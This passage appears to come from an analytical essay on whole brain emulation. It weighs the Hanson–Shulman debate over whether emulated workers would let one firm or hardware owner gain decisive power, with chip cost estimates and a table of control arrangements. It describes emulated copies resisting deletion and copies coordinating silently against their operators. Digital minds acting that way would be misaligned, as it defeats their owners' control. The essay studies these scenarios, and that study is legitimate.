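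Eckersley described the danger of shared aims in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015). A billionaire who manages people badly gets little done today, but an emulation could spend extra money on copies of itself that already want the same things, so a thousand times the resources might give it a thousand times the capacity. He worried that people with dangerous personalities could gain power this way, and that rival groups of emulations might attack first out of fear. The first worry makes the choice of whom to scan more important, since every copy would share any fault in that person's character.

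### Whether research would widen the lead

Hanson argued that being good at making emulations does not make a firm better at reducing their cost. The firm could spend its profits on research, but anyone else with money could fund research too. Shulman replied that the leading firm would get more research for each dollar, because only it could hire emulated experts at cost.

At today's prices the leader would get much less. Renting 1% of the world's chips for a year costs about $7.7 billion. If the 22 copies never slept, they would do as much work as roughly 100 people in ordinary jobs, or 500 if they ran at five times human speed. The same money would employ over 19,000 living professionals at $200 an hour.

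These figures do not refute Shulman's argument, which applies only once a copy is cheaper than an employee. If better software cut the requirement 200-fold, to 100 chips, 1% of the world's chips could run 4,400 copies, which might start to widen the lead as he describes. But living researchers would have to achieve most of that reduction, which could take many years. Meanwhile, the first emulation would be public knowledge or hard to hide, and rivals could hire the leader's staff, raise money and catch up. The more an emulation costs at first, the longer the leader would have to keep its secrets before gaining any advantage from them.

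### When rivals have strong AI

Hanson told the other participants that his scenario left out all machine intelligence other than emulations. Shulman expected emulations to create other kinds, and asked Hanson whether a million copies working a thousand times faster than humans could really fail to build a superhuman AI within a month.

AI systems have arrived before brain emulations, which weakens the last premise more than any of Hanson's replies did. A rival with 1% of the world's chips could run 27,500 to 55,000 copies of a leading AI model instead of 22 emulated researchers. The emulation project would presumably use AI for its research too, so its loyal engineers would add little to its lead. Rivals could also use AI to help them rediscover the project's method.

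Shulman's point about hardware still applies if AI systems can do the research. The supply of skilled people would no longer limit research, and the number of chips would matter more, whether or not anyone ever scans a brain. Owning most of the world's chips might then give a company or government great power, but emulations would not be the main source of that power.

Someone might still want emulations because they trust a particular person more than an AI system. One idea in the discussion of davidad's plan is to scan AI safety researchers and run them faster than living people. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon presents joint work with Shulman on a similar idea. They think emulation might help people build safe AI, though they do not regard it as a stable end state. Schons took up emulation research mainly to reduce the risks from AI, but is now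 less sure that it would help because AI is developing so fast.

If a government put a few emulated people in charge of checking its AI systems, the choice of whom to scan would matter a great deal. Twenty-two copies of one person in that job could have more influence than thousands of emulated lawyers. But their influence would come from the job, which the government could take away.

### Three ways of dividing the inputs

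The table applies the three powers to three possible worlds.

| Who holds the inputs | Who chooses the people | Who decides which copies run | Who directs their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scanner owner, many hardware owners | The scanner owner | Each hardware owner, on its own chips | Each employer, unless the templates are loyal to the scanner owner |
| Many scanner owners, one dominant hardware owner | Anyone who can pay for a scan | Mostly the dominant owner | Mostly the dominant owner, if threats or selection work |
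| Many of both, with one leaked template | Nobody, for the leaked template | Each hardware owner | Each employer, unless the copies organise |

Suppose one company has the only scanner, scans one person a year, and sells the files to 100 operators, each with 1% of the world's chips. After five years there are five templates, and each operator chooses which of them to use for the 22 copies it runs. The company can refuse to sell an operator the sixth person's file, but Shulman's argument fails in this case because the company doesn't control the hardware and so can't stop copies that are already running.

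The company could gain more control by scanning only its own followers, whose copies would then work inside all 100 operators' businesses. Operators who suspected this could run the loyalty tests that Shulman describes, compare results with one another and delete the file. They would be most at risk if they had no other templates and no AI system that could do the work.

The case with many scanners and one dominant hardware owner comes closest to what Shulman feared. An owner with 60% of the world's chips could run 1,320 copies, while everyone else combined could run 880. It could choose among many templates, so no scan subject or scanning company would have lasting bargaining power over it. Copies that displeased it would have to find room on the remaining chips.

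Shulman doubted that such an owner could rely on obedience. In a later post in the debate, he imagines a Google server farm with millions of copies of a programmer called Alice. Customers switch to a new programming language, and copies of another template, Bob, can do the work for less. The Alices learn that Google will soon delete them. He argues that if they accept deletion, emulations are obedient enough for somebody to conquer the world with them, but if they resist, the owners may lose their property.

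As Hanson points out, copies could agree before they start that their lives will end when they can no longer pay for hardware, and keeping that agreement takes much less devotion than fighting a war. Some people who would accept such an end would refuse an order to attack, so an owner could have a peaceful workforce that was useless as an army.

Control also depends on the number of copies. A company's human staff could easily cut the power to 1,320 copies. If each copy needed only 15 chips, the same company could run 1.76 million of them, and would probably use many to guard and maintain its own data centres. The company would be far more powerful in the world, but much less secure against its own emulations.

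Suppose the engineer's file leaks and 100 operators each run 22 copies of her on their own chips. Nobody chose her for loyalty to any of these operators. No operator can stop the copies on other operators' chips, and the original investor can no longer decide who uses her.

The copies themselves might have some power, because they begin with the same memories and can guess how the others will react. Copies at 100 companies could all refuse the same dangerous job without exchanging a message. To plan anything more complicated, they would have to communicate through networks their employers control. They might also no longer agree after a few years of different work.

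The engineer's employers would also share a weakness, because anyone with the file could rehearse a lie or threat on a private copy and then use it on the copies at other companies. A large operator could reduce the risk by using several templates, so that no single trick worked on its whole staff. An operator that could afford only one copy would need someone else to check her decisions.
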